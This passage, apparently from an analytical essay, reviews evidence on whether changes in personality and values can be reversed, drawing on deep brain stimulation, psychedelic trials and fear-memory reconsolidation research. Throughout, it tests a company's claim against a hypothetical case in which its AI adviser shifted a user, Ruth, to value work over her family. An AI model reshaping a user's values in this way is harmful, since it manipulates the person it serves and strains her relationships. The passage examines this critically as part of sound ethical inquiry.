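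Kubu and colleagues came closer to measuring values. They asked Parkinson's patients before treatment which activities they most wanted to be able to do, and afterwards asked them to rank these goals again. Within three months most patients had reordered their goals, but the changes in their activity goals were subtle and unrelated to how much those activities had improved. The researchers conclude that DBS "did not change what participants value most", which goes somewhat further than their result. The result suggests that the improvements didn't cause the reordering, but it doesn't show what did. Still, their conclusion fits the interviews with obsessive-compulsive patients that Pugh and colleagues describe. Some patients felt more themselves after treatment and others found some of their new behaviour alien, but their basic values seemed to stay the same.

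The questionnaire study *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) is one of the few to report a change. It followed 40 patients in Oslo from before surgery until three months after stimulation began. Their scores fell on persistence (carrying on despite frustration) and self-transcendence (spirituality and a sense of connection to something larger). Relatives rated the patients as more likely to act without thinking, although the patients themselves reported no such change. Pham and colleagues conclude that the treatment is associated with greater impulsivity.

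Chance could account for much of this. The researchers compared 17 scores before and after treatment and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one on average (17 × 0.05 = 0.85). The simplest strict correction for 17 comparisons requires a *p*-value below 0.003 (0.05 ÷ 17), and the lowest they found was 0.006. Only 17 relatives completed both questionnaires about impulsive behaviour. The patients' average dose of Parkinson's medication had also roughly halved after surgery. Pham and colleagues point out that the drugs that were reduced are known to make people more impulsive, so the reduction should have made patients less impulsive. But Wilt and colleagues report that cutting this medication can also cause apathy, which might explain why patients gave up more easily.

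For Ruth's purposes, the biggest gap is that the Oslo researchers didn't repeat the questionnaires with the stimulation off. Wilt and colleagues don't discuss any such retest in their review. The studies that switched off the current for a set time, such as the one by Ruge and colleagues, measured movement. The claim that personality changes go away when the current is switched off therefore rests mainly on individual cases and on what clinicians see when they adjust the settings.

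The 2025 reviews do not fill this gap. Torres Díaz and colleagues describe most psychological side effects as rare, transient and reversible with adjustment, and find no clear evidence that DBS changes personality beyond returning people to how they were before they became ill. That return could itself be a very large change for someone who has been ill for twenty years. Sremic and colleagues are less confident, saying that effects on personality and identity remain less well understood and that caregivers often notice them more than patients do.

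### The dispute over the word "reversible"

Doctors often prefer DBS to lesioning, in which a surgeon destroys a small area of the brain, because they regard DBS as reversible. Devan Stahl, Laura Cabrera and a third co-author dispute this in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?*. They point out that inserting the electrodes can itself permanently damage brain tissue. They argue that DBS for psychiatric disorders is a form of psychosurgery and, as Pugh reports, that it should come under the same legal safeguards.

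Pugh accepts that DBS is not wholly reversible but argues that its defenders don't have to claim it is. They can say that many of its important effects stop when the current is switched off, and that this makes it preferable to lesioning, all else being equal. The permanent effects may also be minor, since there is little evidence that the tissue damage has harmed the many people who have had DBS for movement disorders. Pugh adds that this is only a partial answer, because researchers don't yet know enough about the long-term effects.

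He is also not worried that years of stimulation might permanently reorganize the brain. The lasting effect in the dystonia patients was a benefit, and it seems to take years to develop, so patients have plenty of time to get used to the treatment or stop it before anything becomes permanent.

This is a reasonable defence of DBS, but it would not help the company much, because Pugh compares DBS with a treatment that is plainly harder to undo, whereas the company guarantees that it can undo the change. The dystonia patients wanted to move normally, so they had no reason to mind if the improvement lasted. Ruth and her sister, by contrast, disagree about whether Ruth's new priorities are an improvement. Having time to stop is also useful only to people who know that something is happening to them, and Ruth may not have known.

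### Asking the same question with the device on and off

Meier and D'Sa would make practical use of the off switch when patients face decisions. Stimulation can affect whether a patient is legally competent to decide, as it did for the man with mania, and also what a competent patient decides. In one of their invented examples, a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer has to choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a harder one that might remove the tumour. She understands her options equally well with the stimulator on or off. But when it is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems too much to bear, while when it is off, she feels able to face it.

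Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors ask such patients for their decision twice, once with the stimulation on and once with it off. If the answers differ, the paper offers five ways to work out which to follow. If they match, doctors can treat the decision as unaffected by the stimulation. The method only works when the influence wears off quickly, since few hospitals could wait weeks for a slow-acting drug to leave a patient's body before asking again.

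If a patient answers differently with the device on and off, the current is affecting her decision now. Matching answers are less informative. In the study by Ruge and colleagues, symptoms were on average the same with the device on and off, which the researchers took as a sign that years of stimulation had changed the brain. If stimulation had changed a patient's priorities just as durably, she would give the same answer in both states, and her doctors would wrongly conclude that stimulation hadn't affected it. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge that some minor changes in the brain may outlast the current, which is probably a small worry for most medical decisions.

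Suppose the company suspended Ruth's account for a week and then asked whether she still wanted to live in the city. If she said yes, her answer would show only that she didn't need the adviser's continued encouragement to want it. It wouldn't prove that the choice was her own, though the company might present it that way.

### An adviser has no current to cut

Ruth's adviser works through what she learns rather than through an electrode. It is in effect switched off every night when she puts down her phone, and she still wakes up wanting the life she has in the city. Whatever she still wants in the morning doesn't depend on the adviser being active, so closing the account can't end it the way adjusting the current ended the man's mania.

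Some effects of the conversations may still fade once the conversations stop, as effects of stimulation can when it is switched off. If talking things over every evening keeps Ruth annoyed with her sister, the annoyance may fade within days of the last conversation. Her sister might then find her easier to talk to and think the old Ruth was back, even though Ruth's priorities hadn't changed back.

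The after-effects of DBS are a better guide to the rest. The dystonia studies are weak evidence that an influence can be easy to reverse after six months and much harder after five years. Motor circuits may be a poor model for values. But if advice works similarly, tests on new users couldn't support the company's promise to someone who has relied on its product for years.

DBS research also suggests how to run a fairer test. *Onset latency of segmental dystonia after deep brain stimulation cessation* (Levin, Singh and colleagues, 2013) compared real interruptions of stimulation with sham ones, and neither the patients nor the assessors knew which was which. This matters because people who know that an influence has stopped may expect to feel different. Ruth would notice if her adviser stopped replying. Researchers could instead replace it, on a date she didn't know, with a version that discussed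 only her savings, and then ask both her and her sister what had changed.

Even a good trial of that kind would struggle to separate the adviser's effect on Ruth from the effect of months of living differently, just as DBS studies struggle to separate the effects of the current from those of recovery. The lasting effects of a brief influence are easier to see with a drug that someone takes once and that leaves the body within a day or so.

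## Lasting changes after a single psychedelic dose

LSD and psilocybin, the psychoactive ingredient of magic mushrooms, alter perception, mood and the sense of self for several hours. Some people who have taken one of these psychedelics only once say it changed their outlook for months or years. If they are right, a change in outlook can outlast the influence that caused it.

The body clears LSD and psilocybin within about a day. LSD has a half-life in the blood of roughly four hours, according to *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD* (Becker, Klaiber and colleagues, 2022), so less than 2% remains after 24 hours (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). Psilocin, which the body makes from psilocybin, disappears even faster. Someone who feels changed a month after taking psilocybin therefore has no drug left in the body to remove, whereas a doctor can turn down a brain implant years after surgery.

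### Openness to experience

Much of the interest in lasting change goes back to a study of 52 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic and were given varying doses of psilocybin in up to four sessions. Knudsen (2022), in *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, reports that the participants' scores for openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, were higher both one to two months and 14 months later. The change was larger in people who had a more intense "mystical" experience, such as a feeling of unity with everything.

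The result is less certain than it sounds. The researchers pooled two trials with different numbers of doses, and *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that the original trial had found no significant change. Both trials also gave every participant psilocybin at some point, so there was no untreated group for comparison after 14 months. Later results conflict. Knudsen cites a study that also found the increase, but *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* (Schmid and Liechti, 2017) cites one by the original research group that found no change in personality six months after psilocybin.

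Schmid and Liechti gave 16 healthy people LSD on a hospital ward in Basel and followed them for a year. Their average openness was 33.4 out of 48 beforehand and 33.0 twelve months later. Of the five traits measured, only conscientiousness changed, rising from 30.1 to 34.8. Most participants were in their twenties and the study had no long-term comparison group, so it can't show whether the drug or a year of ordinary life caused the rise.

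Yet the participants thought LSD had affected them. Ten of the 14 who answered ranked the session among the ten most meaningful experiences of their lives, and on average they reported better moods and more positive attitudes. In an older experiment, the 24 people who took full doses of LSD were more likely to report lasting effects than those who took amphetamine or a very low dose, but personality tests before and after showed no relevant change. Studies this small could easily miss a modest shift in personality, but they probably wouldn't miss the transformation that some users describe.

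Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon* (Evens, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that tested people between a day and a month after a dose, and found mixed changes in personality, values and attitudes. Older clinical reports describe an "afterglow" that lasts two weeks to a month and then fades, leaving vivid memories. A researcher who tests people two weeks after a dose may be measuring this afterglow, which passes on its own.

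### Changed values in a placebo-controlled trial

The trial reported in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing values directly and is one of the few with a proper comparison group. The paper analysed data from 89 healthy people in London who had randomly received 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg, or a placebo. On day 85, a standard personality questionnaire showed no difference between the groups on any of its five traits. The estimated effect of the higher dose on openness was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval −1.28 to 2.13), so a large change is unlikely but a small one is possible.

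A second questionnaire asked people how their values and attitudes had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). On this measure the groups clearly differed. Their average answers on day 85 included:

| Reported change in | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
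| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

People's reports of how much they had changed barely shifted in the eleven weeks after day 8. The fall in concern with worldly achievement differed significantly from placebo only at the lower dose.

These two results are compatible, because values can change while traits stay the same. But there are good reasons to be cautious about the second questionnaire. It was designed for people who had survived near-death experiences, and nobody has validated it for psychedelics. Participants could almost certainly tell whether they had received psilocybin, and those who expected it to change them may have answered accordingly. The same trial measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, and psilocybin had no significant effect on either. The questionnaire may have shown changes that these measures didn't because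 only the questionnaire relies on people remembering what they used to be like.

The trial therefore provides decent evidence that people believe their values have changed three months after one dose, but much weaker evidence that their values actually changed. This complicates any guarantee to reverse such changes, because a doctor asked to restore a participant's old values would first have to establish whether she had lost them.

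### Beliefs about the nature of reality

Beliefs about the nature of reality may also change and stay changed. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony, asking, for instance, whether the mind is purely a product of the brain and whether everything in the universe has some form of consciousness. After four weeks, the views of the 122 people in the main comparison had shifted away from physicalism, the position that reality is fundamentally physical (a standardised effect of 0.33). The shift was somewhat larger after six months (0.46). Effects of this size are considered small to moderate.

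The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such ceremonies may have been moving in that direction anyway. Timmermann and colleagues therefore asked similar questions in a randomised trial with 59 depressed patients. After six weeks, patients given psilocybin had moved away from physicalism, while those given escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, had not. The difference only just reached significance, on a one-sided test, and six weeks is too short to show much about whether the change is permanent.

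These are beliefs rather than values, but they would be harder to correct than Ruth's belief about the pay freeze, because no table of figures could show that the universe isn't conscious. If someone now spends her weekends differently because she thinks the universe is conscious, her family can argue with her, but they have no decisive evidence.

### A year after treatment for depression

Depression trials have followed people for longer. They measure symptoms rather than values, but they show that a lasting change can look like an effect of the drug until it is compared with a control group. In Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026), *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, 35 patients in Stockholm took either 25 mg of psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that researchers use as a placebo because it has noticeable physical effects. After six weeks,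 nine of the 17 psilocybin patients were in remission, compared with one of 17 in the niacin group. After a year, nine patients in the psilocybin group and seven in the niacin group were in remission.

So the psilocybin group had, on the whole, stayed well, and the niacin group had caught up. Depression comes in episodes, and many people eventually recover from one without a new treatment. The psilocybin patients had changed greatly and lastingly from their past baseline, but they may hardly have changed at all relative to their counterfactual baseline, which the niacin group represents. The difference in symptom scores between the groups was 8.33 points at six weeks and 3.68 at a year, a retention of 44%, but the confidence interval at a year runs from a 9.30-point advantage for psilocybin to a 1.94-point disadvantage. Nearly everyone also guessed correctly which treatment they had received,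 which could have inflated the early benefit.

Follow-ups without a comparison group look more impressive. The 2025 review *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* describes patients whose average score for anxiety and depression fell from 16.45 before psilocybin to 4.38 after about seven months, and was 7.34 after four and a half years. They had kept three-quarters of their early improvement, but nobody knows how they would have felt by then without the drug.

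Two accounts of the same follow-up can give very different impressions. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes prolonged benefit over 52 weeks in patients from a larger trial who had received a single 25 mg dose. Yngwe and colleagues report that the median time to a new depressive event in that group was 92 days. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, another 2026 review, seems about right in concluding that some participants stay better for months, but that it is uncertain what share owe several years of remission to the drug.

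Recovery itself can change a person, which creates the same difficulty as in deep brain stimulation. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a randomised comparison in which openness rose by 0.23 after psilocybin and 0.28 after escitalopram. Personality changed in more ways after psilocybin, but the rise in openness did not require a psychedelic.

### Why a change might outlast the drug

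One physical explanation is that psychedelics may make the brain more plastic for a time, so that new connections form and remain. In pigs, a marker of synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, was higher one day and one week after psilocybin. Knudsen found no comparable data from humans. In a small study without a control group, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded less to pictures of faces a week after people took psilocybin. By one month the response had returned to normal but their positive mood was still elevated, so the change in the amygdala can't be what sustained it.

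If plasticity explains these lasting changes, the drug makes people learn unusually easily for a time, and what they learn then lasts. A second dose might make learning easier again, but it wouldn't by itself move anyone back towards their old values. A more precise treatment would have to change specific connections in the brain, and no one knows which ones.

People may also change because of what the experience meant to them, as they might after a bereavement or a religious conversion. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues found that "oceanic boundlessness", a blissful sense of unity with one's surroundings, statistically accounted for part of the difference between psilocybin and placebo on the values questionnaire. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, depressed patients who reported more insight during their session tended to show larger increases in extraversion three months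 later (r = 0.54). People who respond strongly to the drug might have both a more intense experience and a larger change, so neither finding proves that the experience caused the change.

To reverse such a change, someone would have to make the person forget the experience or see it differently. The person may well resist, because he remembers it as a discovery. Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people for *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, all of whom had volunteered because they had found the drug meaningful. One said: "I know now that there is a greater force that runs the universe." He would presumably see reversing the change as losing that knowledge.

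Suggestion and setting matter too. In some psilocybin trials, researchers spent hours preparing spiritually active volunteers and gave them the drug in a room like a comfortable living room. About 67% had what the researchers counted as a complete mystical experience. On the ward in Basel, where nobody had suggested such an experience, two of 16 participants did. The studies used different drugs, so the setting may not explain the whole gap, but about 5% of the volunteers in the psilocybin trials had a marked or complete mystical experience after taking a placebo.

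Other people can also influence how a session changes someone's beliefs. In the ceremony survey, respondents who felt emotionally in tune with the group changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Belief in fate also rose at first, but the increase was gone after six months, except among first-time users. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture reinforces the idea of a conscious universe more than it reinforces fatalism. If so, moving away from that culture might let some of the other beliefs fade too. A second session among people who held the person's old values might speed this up, but it would be a new influence with an equally uncertain result.

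More than one of these explanations could be true, and the studies so far can't separate them. So a doctor who wanted to reverse the change wouldn't know whether to work on the patient's brain, her understanding of what happened, or the people she spends time with.

### Ending a session early

Ketanserin is the closest thing to an off switch for LSD. It blocks the serotonin receptor through which psychedelics produce their effects, and taking it beforehand prevents almost the whole experience. Becker and colleagues tested whether it also works once the experience has started. They gave 24 healthy people LSD on two days about three weeks apart, followed an hour later by ketanserin on one day and a placebo on the other. Ketanserin shortened the experience from 8.5 hours to 3.5. Four hours after taking LSD, people rated its effect at 9 out of 100 with ketanserin and 80 with the placebo.

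Ketanserin can thus reverse LSD's immediate effects on demand. Whether it also prevents later changes is unknown, because the researchers stopped measuring after 12 hours. A longer follow-up would not have helped much, since every participant also had one full LSD session without ketanserin. To find out, researchers would have to give each person a single dose of LSD, give a randomly chosen half ketanserin as well, and compare the two groups' values months later.

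Ketanserin may come too late to prevent lasting change. The experience peaked at almost the same intensity on both days (89 and 93 out of 100), and scores for mystical experience did not differ significantly. If later change depends on the meaning of the experience, reaching that peak may be enough, even if the rest is cut short. But O'Mahony, Harrington and colleagues (2026) advise caution in *Trip killers*, a review of drugs that could end a bad trip, partly because stopping early might interrupt important emotional processing and insight. That concern assumes that the remaining hours contribute something, which they leave to future trials to test.

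Ketanserin also cannot help someone who decides two months after a session that she dislikes how it changed her. None of the trials described here tried to restore people's earlier personality, beliefs or values once these had changed. Most participants welcomed the changes they reported, so researchers probably had little reason to try.

### Consent to a change that nobody can undo

Even if doctors can't undo a change, they can warn patients that it might happen. The bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti have called for "enhanced consent" to psilocybin treatment, a fuller process than the usual discussion of risks and side effects. The 2025 article *Ritual to relief* gives a common reason for such proposals: the treatment may change patients' personalities and lead them to question their values and beliefs.

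Giving patients more information about a psychedelic may not be enough for informed consent. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) argues that patients deciding whether to take a psychedelic have no access to its effects, including later shifts in their values. Jacobs draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that people can't properly imagine until they have had them. For example, a doctor could tell a lawyer that some patients come to care less about their careers. The lawyer would understand this, but she still wouldn't know what it is like to no longer care about making partner.

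Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough to consent, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. This is convincing for a person who has been severely depressed for years and would accept almost any change that ended the depression. It is less convincing for a healthy volunteer, who has no condition to escape. Even the depressed patient has mainly agreed to feel better, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to care about different things.

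The influence of the setting complicates consent further. *Psychedelic unselfing* argues that value changes caused by psychedelics can respect a person's autonomy when they come from better access to reasons, but warns that some settings could impose values in coercive or partly coercive ways. On this view, patients might need to know something about their therapist's outlook as well as the drug.

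The evidence also affects what a doctor should say about lasting change, and it is more limited than some participants in the ethical debate assume. A doctor could reasonably tell a patient that many people report new priorities months after a single dose, that before-and-after tests have often failed to confirm a change, and that no treatment has been shown to restore the old priorities.

Ruth got no comparable warning when she signed up for help with her savings. By the time she asks the company to undo what its adviser did, the conversations will be long over, and the company will have to work on what she learned from them. That would weaken any claim that she didn't need a warning because the company can undo whatever its adviser does.

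## Whether the learning behind a value can be erased

If the company can't switch off the change its adviser made in Ruth, it might try to remove what she learned, such as her sense that an afternoon at her mother's is wasted. Research on erasing memories has mostly dealt with fear, which is much simpler. Researchers can teach a volunteer a new fear within minutes and measure it by how hard the person blinks at a loud noise.

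### How an extinguished fear comes back

In a typical experiment, a researcher shows someone two pictures and follows only one of them with an electric shock. The person soon starts to sweat when that picture appears, and to blink harder if they hear a noise while it is on the screen. The researcher then shows the picture repeatedly without the shock until the reaction fades. This weakening of a learned response through new experience that contradicts it is called extinction, and exposure therapy for phobias relies on it.

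An extinguished fear can return in three ways: through the passage of time alone (spontaneous recovery), when the person sees the picture somewhere other than where the extinction took place (renewal), or after a reminder, such as a few shocks without any picture (reinstatement). In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat spontaneous recovery as a laboratory model of relapse after therapy, and found 242 studies that had tested it.

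Nobody taught the person to fear the picture again in any of these cases, so the fear must come from the original learning, which extinction left in place. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* points out that people and animals also relearn an extinguished response very quickly. They would presumably need longer if they were starting from nothing. Most researchers conclude that extinction creates a second memory, in which the picture is safe, that competes with the first. *Fear not* (Milton, 2019) describes an influential view that a person's surroundings and internal state determine which memory prevails. On this view, the fear carries over to new times and places more readily than the safety does.

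Extinction may also erase a little of the original learning. Milton cites work in which it eliminated some of the dendritic spines (tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals) that had formed when the animals learned the fear. In rats that had unusually intense extinction training, spontaneous recovery was hard to detect. But a fear that hasn't returned may still do so later, and most of the studies that Anderson and colleagues reviewed waited only about a day before testing.

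The company could try something like extinction on Ruth by arranging a series of pleasant afternoons at her mother's that had no bad consequences for her at work. Her sense of lost time might fade, but it might also return after a few quiet months, at her sister's house, or on the day a colleague got the promotion she wanted.

The same findings give Ruth's sister some hope, because Ruth's attachment to her family formed before the adviser's lessons. If values behave like fears, the attachment may have survived those lessons and could return, though the company could not choose when.

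### Interfering with a recalled memory

Another approach is to change the original memory itself. A reminder brings the memory back and, under the right conditions, makes it unstable. The brain then has to make new proteins to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. If something interferes with this process, which takes a few hours, the memory should be weaker afterwards, or gone.

The idea goes back to the 1960s. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes an experiment in which animals learned that a noise predicted a shock to the foot. An electroconvulsive shock to the brain a day later disrupted this memory only if the animals had just heard the noise again.

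Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived interest with *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000). They trained rats to fear a signal, reminded them of it, and then injected the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. In later tests the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the fear, whether the reminder had come one day or 14 days after training. The drug had no such effect without a reminder, or when it was injected six hours after one. This is strong evidence that recall had made the memory temporarily vulnerable to disruption.

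Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people at the doses that cause amnesia. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* explains why researchers turned to propranolol, a widely used drug that slows the heart. Propranolol also blocks signals that help cells make proteins, though it acts less directly than anisomycin, and people can safely take it at a relative dose similar to the one that caused amnesia in rats.

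In 2009 Merel Kindt and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reported a three-day experiment with propranolol in human volunteers. On the first day, people learned to fear a picture that was paired with a shock. On the second, they took 40 mg of propranolol and saw the picture once without a shock. On the third, their exaggerated startle at the picture had disappeared, and extra shocks didn't bring it back. They still knew that the picture had been paired with a shock, and still expected one when they saw it. The drug did not have this effect when people took it without seeing the picture on the second day. In a later study by the same group, the loss of the exaggerated startle lasted at least a month.

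So even where the method worked, it removed a bodily reaction and left the knowledge intact. If it did the same for Ruth, she might stop feeling restless at her mother's table, but she would still remember the adviser's arguments that she should be somewhere else.

### The failed replications

Kindt's own laboratory then had trouble repeating the result. In *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) gave propranolol to 44 students before the reminder, but the feared picture still startled the students the next day. When the first 24 showed no benefit, the researchers changed the instructions to make the missing shock more surprising, but the other 20 showed no benefit either.

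Thome, Koppe and colleagues (2016), in *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, tested the method independently in Germany. They taught 80 women to fear a spider and a snake, reminded them of only one, and divided them into four groups of 20. One group took propranolol, one took a placebo, one heard neutral information about the animal, and one spent 15 minutes in a massage chair with film trailers and recorded noises. Fear returned in every group after new shocks. The women on propranolol did react differently to the two animals, as the theory predicts, but this was because they reacted unusually strongly to the animal they had not been reminded of. Erasure should have made them react unusually weakly to the animal they had been reminded of.

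In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt, 2017), 40 people learned to fear pictures shown against a photograph of a living room or a garden. The researchers expected propranolol to weaken the fear if the reminder came with the same background as before, but not if it came with the other one. It failed in both cases, and people were as startled by the picture they had been reminded of as by another feared picture that had not been used as a reminder. The paper also mentions, in one sentence, unsuccessful pilot studies with another 51 people.

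The largest of these failures came five years later, when a team that again included Kindt repeated one of the laboratory's most successful experiments with 91 students (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022, *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*). On the first day, a shock followed every second appearance of a picture. The next day, the students saw the picture once, twice or four times without a shock, and all of them took propranolol. Only seeing it twice should have worked. Students would expect no shock the first time, so one appearance would teach them nothing new, and four would contain too many surprises.

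On the third day, none of the three groups was clearly more startled by the feared picture than by a safe one, mainly because the safe picture now startled them more. After three unexpected shocks, the difference returned in all three groups. The students who had seen the picture twice did no better than the others, but this was a weak test because the comparison groups had also lost the difference that propranolol was supposed to remove.

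These results don't prove that propranolol never works. Schroyens and colleagues count at least 11 successful studies from their laboratory, and only the German study among the four failures included a placebo group. In the three Amsterdam failures, ordinary extinction hardly reduced the startle either, which suggests a problem with how people learned the fear or how the researchers measured it. But the published successes probably overstate how well the method works. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* (Batashvili, Sheaffer and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that positive results in this field are more likely to be published, and those 51 pilot participants show how easily negative results can go unseen.

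### Why the theory is hard to refute

Supporters of reconsolidation usually explain a failure by saying that the memory never became unstable. They hold that a reminder can destabilise a memory only if it contains a prediction error, a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens. If there is no mismatch, the person merely remembers, but if the mismatch is large, the person learns something new and extinction begins. There seems to be a "limbo" between the amount that destabilises a memory and the amount that starts extinction, in which neither process occurs. The right amount of mismatch depends on what the person originally learned, so the range that works is narrow and easy to miss.

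Animal studies support this account, and it may well be true. But nobody can observe in a living person whether a memory has become unstable, so researchers infer it from whether the fear has gone a day later. If the fear remains, they can conclude that the reminder didn't destabilise the memory. Bos and colleagues did this when they wrote that they had clearly not triggered reconsolidation, given that the fear had not fallen. As long as researchers can argue this way, no failure to erase a fear in people can count against the theory.

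To avoid circular reasoning, they need a sign of instability other than the success of the treatment. The best candidate so far is a change in how strongly people say they expect a shock, since a surprise should lower that expectation. Stemerding and colleagues looked at this in the 31 students who had seen the picture twice. Thirteen had lowered their expectations and 18 had not, and the two sets of students responded alike on the third day. This is only mild evidence against the defence because, as the researchers say, nobody knows how large a change in expectation would be enough.

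Schroyens and colleagues checked the other usual explanations and found that the age of the memory, the dose, the kind of pictures and the participants' anxiety were all similar to those in earlier successful studies. Either some unknown condition matters, or the earlier successes were due more to chance than they seemed.

Even if reconsolidation works exactly as its supporters think, the researchers who know the procedure best can't reliably trigger it for a fear they created themselves the day before. A company that tried the procedure on Ruth would not know during the treatment whether the memory had become unstable.

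### Results in patients

Fears that people develop in everyday life are usually older than those created in a laboratory, and people have more reason to want to lose them. In the most impressive study, described in *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs*, people who were afraid of spiders faced a live tarantula and then took propranolol. They could touch or even hold spiders for at least a year afterwards, while people who took a placebo, or took propranolol without facing the tarantula, did not improve. A later trial of 36 people by the same laboratory found a trend in favour of the placebo. *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies* combined the drug studies on phobia and trauma and found a fairly large average benefit of 0.71 standard deviations, but the tarantula study accounted for a disproportionate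 share of it.

The most informative recent trial is *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025). In it, 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia stood with their hands on a glass box in front of an open terrarium while a researcher sprayed a tarantula with water to make it move. They then took propranolol or a placebo. When they met spiders again two days later, both groups had improved, with hardly any evidence of a difference between them. Over the following year, the propranolol group did better. The data on how closely people would approach a tarantula were about 35 times more probable if the drug had helped than if it hadn't.

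A third group took propranolol but didn't meet a spider in the laboratory again for four weeks, and they did no better than the placebo group. If the drug had simply erased the fear, the delay shouldn't have mattered. Peters and colleagues suggest that people also had to discover that they could go near a spider, because a phobia is tied to beliefs about oneself, such as "I can't cope with spiders". The groups had only 22 to 25 people each, and propranolol lowered heart rate and blood pressure no more than the placebo did, so the drug may not have caused the later advantage. But if even a fear of spiders involves a self-image that a pill can't change, Ruth's idea of herself as an independent professional is unlikely to be easier to change.

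Clinicians also use the method to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome*, a 2026 pilot study, describes a version in which patients write one or two pages about their worst memory, in the present tense and with at least five bodily sensations. They read the account aloud in six weekly sessions of 10 to 25 minutes, and take propranolol about 75 minutes before each reading. The treatment is meant to make the memory less distressing, and patients who finish it can still say what happened to them.

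*Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review, reports that findings in animals have translated inconsistently to patients and that randomised trials in this disorder have had mixed results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* describes a trial in which 40 people in Nepal completed six weeks of either this therapy or paroxetine, a common antidepressant. Both groups improved, and after 26 weeks nobody who was still being followed scored above the cut-off for the disorder. But paroxetine isn't supposed to work by blocking reconsolidation, and no group went untreated, so the trial can't show that the therapy weakened a memory.

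### Interfering without a drug

A chatbot company can't prescribe propranolol, but it could try to interfere with a memory through conversation. The best-known drug-free method is to remind people of a fear, wait ten minutes, and then start extinction while the memory is supposedly unstable. The first test of this method in humans found that the fear did not return. Marinos, Simioni and Ashbaugh (2022), in *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*, report that a later preregistered replication failed and that the original result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

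Their own experiment with 48 students was mostly negative too. The students' sweating in response to the pictures increased again in every group, with or without a reminder. Startle responses gave a more favourable result, but only in a later analysis limited to the students who had learned the fear.

Some researchers remain hopeful. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, suggests that the method could permanently erase fears without medication. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, an experiment published later that year, found a lasting loss of fear, but the paper acknowledges the failures and says that researchers still need more evidence that reconsolidation is the cause.

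Fears are also a poor match for Ruth's memories, which are mostly of what the adviser told her. Batashvili and colleagues studied memories of that kind. In their first experiment, 40 people learned pairs of pictures. The next day the researchers reminded them of some pairs, taught them competing pairs for others, did both for a third set, and left the rest alone. If a reminder makes a memory unstable, competing pairs should damage it most when people learn them right after the reminder.

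Instead, people remembered the pairs better on the third day if they had been reminded of them before the competing material. They recognised 92% of the pairs they had been reminded of and 85% of the others. In a second experiment, 52 people recalled short stories. They scored 5.73 on average when a reminder had come before a competing story and 3.62 when they had read only the competing story. This was a weaker test because the competing stories had little effect by themselves. A third experiment, with revised materials, also found no extra damage after a reminder.

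Reminders can also strengthen fears. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation* (Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), mice became more afraid after recalling a frightening experience too briefly for extinction to start. If the company took Ruth back through the adviser's arguments one at a time to weaken them, it might instead help her learn them better.

### Apparently erased memories that came back

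An animal that no longer reacts to a signal may have lost the memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Researchers can now tell these apart in mice by labelling the neurons that are active while the animal learns something, then later switching them on with light, a technique called optogenetics. These neurons form an engram, the physical trace of a memory.

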